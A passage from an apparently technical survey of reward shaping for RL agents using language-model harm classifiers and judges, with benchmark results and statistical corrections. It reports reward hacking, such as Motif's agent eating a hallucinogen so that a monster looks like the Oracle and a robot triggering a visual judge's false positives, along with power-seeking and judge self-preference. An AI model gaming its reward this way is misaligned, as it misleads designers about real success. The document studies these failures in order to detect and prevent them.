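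Suppose the agent can take the key from the caretaker's pocket, wake him and ask for it, or search a storeroom for a spare. The table uses invented Q-values and harm scores, with a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 2. Each harm score $f$ is a probability, and the corresponding raw score is $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$.

| Action | Q | Harm score | Q after penalty | $P_{\text{RL}}$ | $P_{\text{attribute}}$ | Mixture, α = 0.5 |
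|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key from his pocket | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 66.5% | 0.8% | 33.7% |
| Wake him and ask | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 24.5% | 30.5% | 27.5% |
| Search the storeroom | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.0% | 68.6% | 38.8% |

With the penalty, an agent that picks the highest-value action wakes the caretaker. This works only if $\lambda$ is more than 1, the gap in value between stealing and asking. The threshold also makes the penalty crude, since a harm score of 0.51 gets the same penalty as 0.99 and a score of 0.49 gets none. If all three actions exceed the threshold, they all get the same penalty, so the agent still steals the key.

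The mixture is instead equivalent to flipping a weighted coin at each step to decide which of the two policies to follow, so the agent still steals the key 7% of the time at $\alpha = 0.9$. Waking the caretaker is reasonable by both standards, but it is never the most likely action. Theft is most likely when $\alpha$ is below about 0.46, and searching the storeroom is most likely above that.

Neither formula determines how strong the restraint should be. Game points and harm scores have no common unit, so a penalty that prevents theft in one game may be too small to prevent it in another that awards ten times as many points. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) lists this problem, how to make a principled trade-off between reward functions that can't be compared, among the technical complications of bringing moral philosophy into reinforcement learning.

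### Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested the penalty in 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. Their annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally significant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft is a 2 and attempted theft is a 1. By design, the labels leave out whether something else might justify the act.

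The games' scores were a poor moral guide. When experts played for the maximum score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral.

The agent in these experiments used a small language model to propose actions and a Q-learning network to choose among them. The conscience was RoBERTa, another small language model, which the researchers fine-tuned on everyday scenarios that people had judged right or wrong. It scored each proposed action, written as a short sentence such as "I take the key." The penalty was 10, which amounted to a ban. The researchers used the games' labels only for evaluation, except in tests where those labels replaced the classifier.

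| Agent | Harm to others per episode | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, penalty added to the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, penalty on Q-values | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Correct labels, penalty added to the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Correct labels, penalty on Q-values | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The penalty on Q-values reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of points. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its table.) Correct labels improved the results greatly, which suggests that the classifier was the weakest part of the method. It answered only 63.4% of questions correctly on a hard test of everyday morality.

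Penalising the reward worked less well, even with correct labels. One likely reason is that the agent has to commit a harmful act before it can learn from the penalty, whereas a penalty on Q-values applies before the agent acts. The agent with the conscience did less harm throughout training, which matters for any agent that learns in the real world. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a reward penalty has the advantage of coming after the action, so it can take the consequences into account.

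The threshold was crude, but it worked better than a penalty proportional to the classifier's score. The proportional penalty raised harm to 2.42 and lowered the share of points to 3.08%, because small, meaningless differences in the score began to influence the agent's choices.

The finding that restraint barely lowers the score may not hold for more capable agents, because these agents earned less than 4% of the available points. An agent that can hardly solve a puzzle loses few points when it is barred from stealing. A better player would reach more situations in which the game rewards harm.

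### How much harm the games require

In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used the same games but applied moral judgements earlier, when training the agent's action generator. They weighted each training example by $1 - P(\text{bad})$, where $P(\text{bad})$ is the probability that the action is bad according to Delphi, the model trained on crowd workers' moral judgements. The generator therefore seldom proposed harmful actions, and the agent needed no penalty during play.

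This agent earned 3.76% of the points. It did 25% less harm per percentage point earned than an agent with the Jiminy Cricket penalty. Adding a penalty to its reward as well made it worse on both measures, with 2.45% of the points and more harm. The researchers suggest that pursuing points and avoiding harm at the same time makes learning noisier.

They also reversed the weighting, so that the agent learned to prefer actions Delphi disliked. It did much more harm and earned slightly fewer points (3.49%). Preferring harmful actions evidently did not help the agent score, at least in the parts of the games these agents reached.

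Results from much stronger players support the same conclusion. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) tested language models by having them play the 25 games directly for up to 500 steps, with the official hint booklets in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 completed 60.4% of the games' essential milestones with an average harm score of 17.2, while xAI's Grok 4 completed 61.4% with a harm score of 31.4. Nearly half of Grok 4's harm was therefore unnecessary for that amount of progress. Without the hints, o3 made about half as much progress and did slightly more harm (18.7).

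All these harm scores depend on labels that people only partly accept. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowd workers 210 labelled situations, along with the 15 turns before each one. The workers agreed with the label on whether an action was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label, including who was affected and how seriously, only 24% of the time. They also disagreed with each other, but less often. Context probably explains part of the gap between workers and labels, since the workers could see why the player had broken into a house and the labels don't account for the reason. An agent that followed the labels perfectly would sometimes hold back when most people would think it should act.

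### MACHIAVELLI

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent picks actions from a menu, so it doesn't have to invent commands. The labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, killing and spying. They also record gains in power, such as money or social influence, and losses to other characters' wellbeing.

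*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents trained only on reward achieved the most goals in these games and committed the most violations. Language models such as GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between ethical behaviour and success. Pan and colleagues' remedy was an artificial conscience that predicts harm and applies the penalty formula during training.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the mixture as an alternative that needs no retraining. They chose ten of the benchmark's 30 test games and trained a separate agent on each to maximise points. They also trained a classifier for each kind of harm, using human labels from other games. They then mixed the classifiers' outputs into the trained agents' choices during play.

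The classifiers caught 89.6% of harmful actions on average, but they also raised many false alarms. The published scores imply that only about 11% of the actions flagged for killing, and about 1% of those flagged for unfair treatment, involved those harms. These harms are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless actions produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

In the table, points are a percentage of the total available. Violations and power are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100 on each.

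| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward only | 29.67 | 162 | 164 |
| Conscience during training | 27.65 | 106 | 106 |
| Mixture, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Mixture, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Llama 2 7B, asked to score points | 12.84 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 7B, asked to be good | 12.39 | 97 | 99 |
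| Correct labels, reward ignored | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that the mixture with $\alpha = 0.5$ reduced violations by 62 points, but choosing at random reduces them by the same amount. The mixture kept only about 20% of the points the reward-only agent earned beyond the random agent's score. The training-time conscience kept 89% of those extra points and removed 91% of the extra violations. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the mixture had as many violations as the training-time conscience but earned 8 fewer points.

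This comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixture. Each mixture row averages several agents, each steered away from a single kind of harm, such as killing or deception. An agent steered away from deception has no reason to avoid theft, but its thefts still count towards the total. The trained conscience penalised several kinds of harm at once. The row for correct labels has the same limitation as the mixture rows, which helps explain why its total is still 82.

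The mixture looks much better when each agent is scored on the harm it was meant to avoid:

| Harm | Reward only | Conscience during training | Mixture, α = 0.5 | Mixture, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 101 | 50 |
| Deception | 142 | 98 | 79 | 65 |
| Manipulation | 167 | 105 | 84 | 76 |
| Stealing | 134 | 105 | 93 | 71 |

Most of these figures are well below 100, so the classifiers do more than make the agent's choices random. But the lowest figures come from agents that ignore the reward and score no better than chance. The reward-only agents also varied widely between games, and with only ten games, the differences for stealing, spying, trespassing and money were not statistically significant.

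Steering agents away from killing also tended to reduce theft and power-seeking, but it was associated with more deception and spying. In the menus, a lie is often the milder alternative to violence. A designer who restrains only the worst act should therefore check what the agent does instead.

### What the lost points mean

Good behaviour explains only part of the fall from 29.67 to 15.6 points. The games sometimes require a violation to progress or to unlock an achievement, and an agent that refuses should lose those points. A designer could recover them only by weakening the restraint.

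This unavoidable part is probably small, because the trained conscience lowered the score by only 2 points. Most of the mixture's loss probably has other causes. False alarms steer the agent away from harmless actions that it needed. The mixture also interrupts plans, since a classifier that looks at one scene at a time may send the agent away from a place it spent twenty moves reaching. The agent can learn a different route to the points only if the penalty is present during training.

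The mixture still has a practical advantage, because changing $\alpha$ or choosing a different harm to avoid doesn't require retraining the agent, which takes hours. That would suit a designer who has bought a finished agent, or who has to use the same agent in buildings with different rules. But anyone who can adjust the restraint can also turn it into an incentive to do harm. By changing a sign, Mujtaba and colleagues made agents with a trained conscience seek out harm, and killing rose from 102 to 163.

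The measured trade-off also depends on how harm is counted. MACHIAVELLI's total counts a lie and a murder as one violation each. In Jiminy Cricket, two thefts count for more than one murder. Both benchmarks add up harm over a whole game, so an agent that survives longer has more chances to do wrong. Phan and colleagues recommend dividing the total by the number of steps when games differ in length.

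### Prompting a model that has no moral training data

The classifiers in these experiments learned from thousands of human labels. A designer can instead prompt a general language model to evaluate an action, which requires no labels.

Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, had GPT-3.5 rate events from −10 to 10 and used the ratings as rewards in small grid worlds. The agent had to collect a key and reach a door, and the shortest path went through a vase. An ordinary agent broke the vase 215 times in 300 test episodes, while the agent with GPT-3.5's ratings never did. The ratings also limited exploration: the agent refused to enter a badly rated square with a probability proportional to how bad the rating was, so it refused to break a vase (−3) 30% of the time and to kill a person (−10) every time.

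The ratings changed sensibly with context. The agent avoided showering or changing clothes on its way to the door when the prompt described a public place, but did both when it described a private one.

A second world had two routes, one that required killing a person and one that required breaking ten vases. The ratings for the ten vases add up to −30, and no event can be rated below −10, so an agent that maximises the sum of the ratings would kill the person. Even four vases would outweigh a life. When Wang asked GPT-3.5 to compare the two complete outcomes, it picked the broken vases. Adjusting the Q-values with such comparisons eventually led the agent to take the route with the vases.

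There is good reason to ask about whole outcomes when the effects of an agent's actions can accumulate. Separate ratings assume that enough small harms always equal a large one, and on a short scale, absurdly few are enough. However, the agent in this experiment received a written description of every event, such as "breaking a vase", before it acted. In an unfamiliar building, a person or a system would have to predict that the vase will break.

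### The cat in Homegrid

Whittingham, in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values*, removed those descriptions and let the model judge from pictures. Homegrid is a simple simulated home in which a robot has to reach a piece of fruit. Whittingham placed a cat between the robot and the fruit. If the robot drives over the cat, it dies and leaves a bloodstain.

The experiment had four stages:

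1. Whittingham trained a robot only to reach the fruit quickly. It found the fruit in 99.0% of episodes, and the cat survived in 37.6%.
2. GPT-4o-mini looked at the images from 10,000 of these episodes. The prompt said that they showed a domestic helper robot and asked what happened, then whether the robot's actions aligned with human values. It did not mention the cat or any particular value.
3. A reward model learned to predict the yes-or-no verdicts. It matched GPT-4o-mini on 97.6% of episodes it had not seen before.
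4. The robot trained again with a reward of zero for any episode that the reward model predicted would get a "no".

The last stage is stricter than a penalty because a robot that kills the cat gets zero reward, however fast it is. But a robot that runs out of time would also get zero, so it would have no reason to spare the cat when it couldn't reach the fruit. Whittingham therefore gave a small reward for harmless episodes that ran out of time, and kept it below the reward for even the slowest success.

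| | Reward only | First round with verdicts | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat survives | 37.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Robot finds the fruit | 99.0% | 89.9% | 94.1% |
| Average number of steps | 11.5 | 20.7 | 17.2 |

In the second round, Whittingham raised the reward for harmless failures and trained the robot for longer, which improved both its safety and its success rate. Some of the extra steps come from taking the longer way around the cat, and others from hesitation, as the robot sometimes seemed reluctant to go near the cat.

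GPT-4o-mini judged most episodes correctly without being told what to look for. It approved 3,748 of the 3,760 episodes in which the cat lived and rejected 6,052 of the 6,240 in which the cat died. It approved the other 188, or 3.0% of the deaths. In many of these, it mistook the bloodstain for a spill and praised the robot for trying to clean it up, which is an error in understanding the scene rather than a sign of bad values.

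The wording of the question mattered even more. When Whittingham asked whether the robot's actions "violate" human values instead of whether they "align with" them, nearly all the verdicts were negative, even for harmless episodes, so the robot could not have learned anything from the verdicts. A designer would notice such a complete failure immediately, but a wording that distorted only a tenth of the verdicts would be harder to spot, so it is worth checking a sample by hand before training.

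The experiment is small, with one animal, one kind of harm and four possible moves. The training also discards most of GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. As Whittingham points out, a robot that has learned to avoid cats may still run over a dog, although GPT-4o-mini would surely judge that to be wrong. Whittingham suggests predicting the result of each action and querying the language model about it before the robot moves. This would use that knowledge but require more queries and a reliable model of the home.

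### Choosing a judge

A trained classifier is fast enough to check every action, and its errors can be measured on labelled examples. But it covers only the harms that people labelled, and it is least reliable for the rare ones. A prompted model can flag harms that nobody listed in advance, which is needed in an open-ended environment. Its errors are harder to measure, and they depend on the wording of the question and whether the model interprets the scene correctly.

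Asking the acting model to behave well is simpler than adding a judge, but the evidence for it is weaker. In Mujtaba and colleagues' games, instructing Llama 2 to be good reduced its violations only from 104 to 97, although that model is small and old. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language model agents in repeated dilemmas where cooperation was clearly the moral choice. The agents often failed to cooperate, particularly when cooperating reduced their own payoff. A separate judge has no payoff in the game, so it doesn't have the same incentive.

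The two kinds of judge can also work together. A classifier could screen every step, with a threshold low enough to miss very little, and pass the actions it flags to a larger model. If about nine in ten flags are false alarms, as they are for killing, the larger model can clear most of them and spare the agent needless detours. The larger model should also check any action the agent can't undo, even if the classifier doesn't flag it, because the classifier's training data may contain no examples of that harm.

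## What goes wrong when an agent optimises the estimate, and what helps

A language model's value estimates can be right on average and still mislead an agent that always picks the highest one. An option's estimate can be high because the option is good or because the model overrated it, and picking the highest estimate favours both kinds of option. Training makes this worse, because the agent can learn to bring about situations that the model overrates. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the measured reward without doing what its designer wanted.

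### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent has to choose one of ten corridors to explore. The corridors' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the language model's estimate of each value contains an independent error with the same distribution, so the estimates have a variance of 2. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The corridor with the highest estimate therefore has an average estimate of $1.54 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.18$, but its true value averages only half that, 1.09.

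*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero because its estimate is unbiased, so the chosen option's overestimate must average at least zero.

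The optimiser's curse is worst when the options are equally good. With three such options, the agent overestimates the value of its choice by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and with ten, by 1.54. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007), and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. The curse therefore matters little when an agent chooses between a key and a pool of lava, but it can be large when the agent chooses among ten similar corridors.

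The correction is to shrink each estimate towards what the agent would have expected without it. Let $V$ be an option's true value, with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and let the estimate be $v = V + X$, where the error $X$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. For normal distributions, the best prediction of $V$ from $v$ is a straight line with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(V,v)/\mathrm{Var}(v)$. If the error is independent of the true value, the covariance is just $s^2$, so

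$$E[V \mid v] = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(v-m)$$

In the example the fraction is ½, which turns 2.18 into 1.09.

Shrinking all the estimates by the same fraction keeps them in the same order, but it can still change the decision when the agent compares the highest estimate with an option of known value, such as staying put. When some estimates are less reliable than others, they shrink more, so the order can change too. Suppose a familiar corridor has an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25, and an unexplored wing has an estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of 3. With $m = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$, the corridor's estimate shrinks to 1.2 and the wing's to 0.5, so the agent should take the corridor.

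### When the errors are not independent

A language model's errors are rarely independent. An optimistic prompt, for example, may raise every estimate at once. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the correction for $K$ options that share one error of variance $c^2$ and also have individual errors of variance $e^2$. If $\bar v$ is the average estimate, the corrected value of option $k$ is

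$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(v_k-\bar v) + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2+Kc^2}\,(\bar v-m)$$

Suppose both kinds of error have a variance of 0.5, the ten corridors have an average estimate of 2, and the best has an estimate of 3. The simple formula gives the best corridor a value of 1.5, but this one gives 0.97. When every corridor looks unusually good, a shared error is the more likely explanation. It doesn't change which corridor ranks first, but it can lead the agent to explore when it should have stayed where it was.

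Errors that only some options share are harder to correct. If the model overrates shiny objects, it will give similar answers when asked about a brass lamp twenty times, and the small spread will make the estimate look reliable. A designer who used that spread to measure an error variance of 0.1, when the real figure was 1, would shrink an estimate of 2.18 to 1.98 instead of 1.09.

The formula also fails if the error depends on the true value. Suppose hotels with the worst rooms write the most flattering descriptions. If the errors have a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.75 with the true values, the slope of the line is −0.25, so rooms with higher estimates are worse on average. Shrinking the estimates towards the mean wouldn't fix this, because the agent needs to reverse the ranking.

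### Motif and the hallucinated Oracle

Training lets an agent do more than select overrated options, as the Motif experiments showed. To find the Oracle in NetHack, an agent would normally have to go more than five levels down. But when Klissarov and colleagues looked at how their agent, trained on both Motif's reward and the environment's, was completing this task, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned a different procedure:

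1. It survives for up to thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate.
3. It looks for another monster and stays near it without attacking, even if the monster attacks first.
4. While the hallucination lasts, the monster's appearance keeps changing. It may look like a yeti, for example.
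5. Eventually the monster looks like the Oracle. The environment checks only whether a nearby character has the Oracle's appearance, so it declares the task complete.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where combining two rewards leads to bad behaviour even though each leads to acceptable behaviour alone. The agent trained only on the environment's reward never found the trick. To exploit the faulty check, an agent had to be able to fight and stay alive, and it learned both from the language model's preferences, even though those preferences don't favour hallucination as such.

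The name slightly understates the problem with the environment's reward, which was flawed from the start. Agents trained on it alone probably behaved acceptably only because they were too weak to exploit the flaw. Designers who test each reward separately can miss such flaws, because a value estimate that makes an agent more capable can expose faults in any other reward it receives.

Rewording the prompt to the language model removed the behaviour. The new prompt called the game texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for a comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. The agent trained on the resulting preferences went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The two prompts led to about the same performance on the ordinary game score.

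Nobody could have predicted this from reading the two prompts, and another rewording might bring the hallucinations back. Repairing the success check is more reliable than rewording the prompt. When the check counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating, Motif still solved the task, though less often.

### False positives in visual rewards

Robots have no game messages to read, so designers increasingly use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to assess whether a video shows a completed task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a nut on a peg, using only these assessments as the reward. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often labelled the task complete too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up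 the nut, and the robot learned to trigger these false positives.

False positives do so much harm because real successes are rare at first. On clips of a task in which the robot puts a can into a container, the model recognised 100% of the completed cases but also approved 26.1% of the unfinished ones. If an agent early in training succeeded in 1% of its attempts and the same error rates applied, only 3.7% of its rewards would be for real successes. The model also tends to approve the same kinds of failure, so the agent can soon learn to produce them every time.

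The researchers' remedy, Demo2Reward, fits the wording of the question to a few demonstrations:

1. A person or a script demonstrates the task, three times in the simulations.
2. The system cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at different moments, each labelled as finished or unfinished.
3. A second vision-language model sees some of the judge's mistakes and rewrites the instruction.
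4. The system keeps the new instruction if it scores better on all the clips. The score is the share of unfinished clips the judge rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips it accepts.
5. It repeats this for 100 steps, in ten separate runs, and uses the best instruction for training.

For the can, this lowered the false-positive rate from 26.1% to 0% and the true-positive rate from 100% to 68.8%. Missing almost a third of the successes slows learning, but it doesn't give the robot anything to exploit. Across four other simulated tasks, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% compared with the original wording. On a real robot that puts a lid on a pot, the policy did as well as one trained on a hand-written test of success.

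Some fitted judges accept very little. For a square nut, the true-positive rate fell from 33.3% to 6.7%. Some instructions also depend on incidental details of the scene. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceives it that way, and another requires a small green dot near the coffee machine. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that a change in lighting or camera angle could make such an instruction useless.

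A more serious limit is that every unfinished clip comes from a demonstration that went on to succeed. The clips don't include the strange failures that a robot will produce while learning, so 0% on them doesn't guarantee 0% in training. Specialised models can fail too. RoboReward, which other researchers had fine-tuned on a large collection of robot videos, led to no consistent success in the simulated tasks, perhaps because those videos showed real robots.

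A larger agent doesn't solve the problem. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes to answer safe questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward was based only on the form of the answer and was biased towards refusals. With this reward, a strong judge classed 42.6% of the smallest model's answers and 18.3% of the largest model's as reward hacking. But 54.9% of the largest model's answers were still worse than before this training. When the reward was also based on a comparison with a reference, that share fell to 26.4%.

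Adding a check of the visual evidence reduced hacking when a vision-language model judged the evidence, but increased it when the check searched the answers for keywords. The two checks were tested on different kinds of question, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Unfamiliar situations, poor captions and self-preference

A language model also makes mistakes even when no agent is optimising its estimates, for example when a situation is unlike anything in its training text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that many trained reward models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of what they judge changes. It adds that accuracy on a standard test may not predict how useful a reward model is for search or training.

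Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes an agent towards behaviour that was rare in the judge's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. An agent in an unfamiliar building may therefore do things nobody has seen, as well as encounter things nobody has written about.

The caption can also cause failures by leaving out information, which better judgement can't recover. Motif's reward, for example, depends only on the text of the game's message, so "The door opens." earns the same score whether the room behind the door contains treasure or a monster. Captions can be wrong too, as when the judge in the Homegrid experiment mistook a dead cat's bloodstain for a spill.

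Models can also favour work labelled with their own developer's name, as Claude Code did when it judged proofs attributed to different models. An agent that uses the same model to propose and score plans may have a similar bias. If the model wrongly predicts that a key fits a door, it will suggest trying the key and give that suggestion a high score. Hiding who wrote each plan prevents favouritism based on names, but it doesn't correct errors that the planner and judge share.

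### Signs in the logs

The average reward can't reveal these failures because it rises in all the worst cases. A designer needs to compare the estimates with at least one measure of success that the agent isn't trained on.

| Failure | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| Optimiser's curse | Chosen options turn out worse than their estimates, while options taken at random match theirs on average |
| A faulty reward from the environment | Successes rise without the steps that normally precede them, as when Motif's agent "found" the Oracle on the first level |
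| False positives in a visual reward | Predicted reward rises while a separate test of success stays flat |
| Unfamiliar situations | Estimates match results in familiar places but not in new ones, or start to change when the question is reworded |
| Poor captions | States with the same caption lead to very different results |
| Self-preference | The model rates its own plans above other plans that succeed equally often |

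The test for the optimiser's curse requires the agent to choose an option at random now and then, which is acceptable only where mistakes do little harm. Without random choices, the designer can't tell whether estimates are too high because of the curse or because the model overrates everything.

Yao and colleagues offer a more specific measure for training. They compare the agent's answers before and after reinforcement learning, select the cases where the reward went up, and calculate what share of them a stronger judge classes as hacking. If the judge finds hacking in 30% of all cases but in 50% of those where the reward went up, the improvement in reward comes disproportionately from hacking. In several of their experiments, the rate was higher among the cases with improved rewards, which suggests that training was creating new failures as well as preserving old ones.

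### Letting the model abstain

The easiest remedy is to let the language model abstain. Motif's model could answer "neither", and *Mind the Gap* found that rankings built without forced answers better predicted later choices. Motif also ignores scores below a threshold, but the choice of threshold barely affected the agent's performance.

Abstention works only when the model can detect when it is uncertain, and overconfident models often can't. The designer also has to decide what reward the agent receives when the model abstains. If the agent normally loses 0.01 per step, a reward of zero gives it an incentive to seek out states that the model can't judge. Giving the agent its recent average reward avoids that incentive. Before a step that it can't undo, the agent should treat an abstention as a reason to ask a person.

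### Combining several judges

Averaging several judges cancels errors they don't share. If $k$ judges each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five judges with independent errors reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.2 and raises the average value of the corridor the agent picks from 1.09 to 1.41. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68 and the average value rises only to 1.19. At that correlation, adding more judges cannot bring the variance below 0.6. Using five copies of one model with different prompts may therefore help little. Models from different developers are a better choice, although their errors may still be correlated because they have read much of the same text.

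For a yes-or-no reward, the designer can require every judge to approve. If two judges each approve 26.1% of unfinished attempts and their mistakes are independent, both approve only 6.8%, but the rate stays at 26.1% if the same pictures fool both. The agent will look for those pictures, so agreement between judges at the start of training is weak evidence of agreement at the end. A growing gap between their scores is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't reveal mistakes the judges share.

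### Shrinkage in practice

Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. Choosing a rewrite this way is the same selection problem as picking a corridor. With 16 questions, the best rewrite's real advantage over its rivals was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. Shrinking the measured advantages brought their average to within 0.6 percentage points of the truth, from 5.0 points away.

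But over complete runs, accepting a rewrite only if its shrunken gain was positive produced no better systems than accepting every apparent improvement. This may be because the system reuses the same questions, so a rewrite that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score. Later rewrites have to beat that score, which already makes the rule of accepting every apparent improvement cautious.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applied a similar correction to rankings of language models and also found that it reduces the winner's inflated score but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank. This result and the rewriting experiments both suggest that shrinkage is most useful for deciding whether an option is worth the resources it uses, and least useful for choosing between nearly tied options.

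### Limiting the optimisation

A designer can also limit how far the agent goes in pursuit of the estimate, usually by penalising the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a trusted base policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the success of this penalty depends on how often the estimate contains enormous errors. If the errors are independent of true value and light-tailed, meaning that huge ones are exceedingly rare, relaxing the penalty lets the agent reach arbitrarily high true value, assuming true value has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high score and barely diverge from the base policy, but are no better than it.

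Suppose the base policy enters a broken state once in a million attempts, and the estimate there is wrongly 10,000. A policy that enters it once in a thousand attempts raises its average score by about 10. A KL penalty barely discourages this, because visits are still so rare that the policy's KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.006. If scores under the base policy instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.11.

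In samples from two open reward models, Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores, which is reassuring, but they doubt that the errors are independent of true value in practice. The simplest protection they suggest is to bound the reward. Ratings from 1 to 10 and probabilities already have limits, but fitted utilities and prices don't. In the hotel study, for example, the price for club access came out at HK\$92,562. Bounding each reward doesn't bound the total, so an agent can walk in circles and collect a modest reward forever.

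Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), are another way to limit optimisation. The agent ranks a base policy's actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how often the base policy would take them, instead of taking the top one. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something disastrous, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance, however much the model overestimates how good that action is.

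The same limit applies to good actions. If the base policy finds the Oracle once in 1,000 games, a quantiliser that ranks whole games can find her at most once in 100. When the errors are ordinary noise, quantilising also lowers the agent's average value without any benefit. Picking at random from the three of the ten corridors with the highest estimates yields 0.75 on average, while picking the top one yields 1.09. An agent that quantilises every step separately has a weaker guarantee, because the factor of $1/q$ can multiply from step to step.

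Making $q$ very small brings the original problem back. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that picks at random from everything above a score threshold. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually makes the agent no better than one that ignores the estimates. A quantiliser therefore needs a base policy that is already fairly safe and a moderate $q$, and an agent in a completely new environment may have neither.

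### Fresh labels on new behaviour

Motif's language model judged messages from games played by an earlier agent, and the reward stayed fixed as the new agent improved. The obvious remedy is to keep labelling the current agent's behaviour, as ONI does. The most useful states to label are those with the highest predicted rewards, because errors there attract the agent most. Labelling a random sample as well helps keep the reward accurate elsewhere.

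Fresh labels aren't always necessary. Klissarov and colleagues excluded every observation from games that scored more than 700 points, and Motif's performance dropped only slightly. A better player probably sees many of the same messages as a worse one. Fresh labels should matter more where new behaviour produces new kinds of observation, as it does with video observations.

They also can't correct a systematic error, since a judge that mistakes a bloodstain for a spill once will probably do so again. They wouldn't have stopped the Oracle exploit either if the environment had kept rewarding hallucinations. Both problems require a change outside the language model.

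Fresh test cases are useful even when fresh training labels aren't. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final system scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 reused questions than on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the bias on average, although a single measurement was off by about 6 points. An agent's designer could likewise set aside some rooms of the building for testing and never train the agent there.

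### Human spot checks

People discovered the Oracle exploit by watching the agent play. They didn't need a large sample, because nearly every success was a hallucination. If a fraction $p$ of episodes contains a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ randomly chosen episodes is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing one, a person has to watch 9 episodes if the failure occurs in 30% of them, 29 if it occurs in 10%, and 299 if it occurs in 1%.

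Sampling the highest-scoring episodes finds exploits faster, because the agent is learning to repeat those episodes. Developers should check the model's verdicts before training as well, to catch a badly worded question like the one in Homegrid.

Spot checks are least likely to catch rare disasters and failures that look like success on camera. A reviewer who sees the same five frames as the judge may make the same mistake, so the reviewer should have information that the judge lacks, such as a second camera angle or the state of the lock.

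## How the estimates compare with learned and hand-written values

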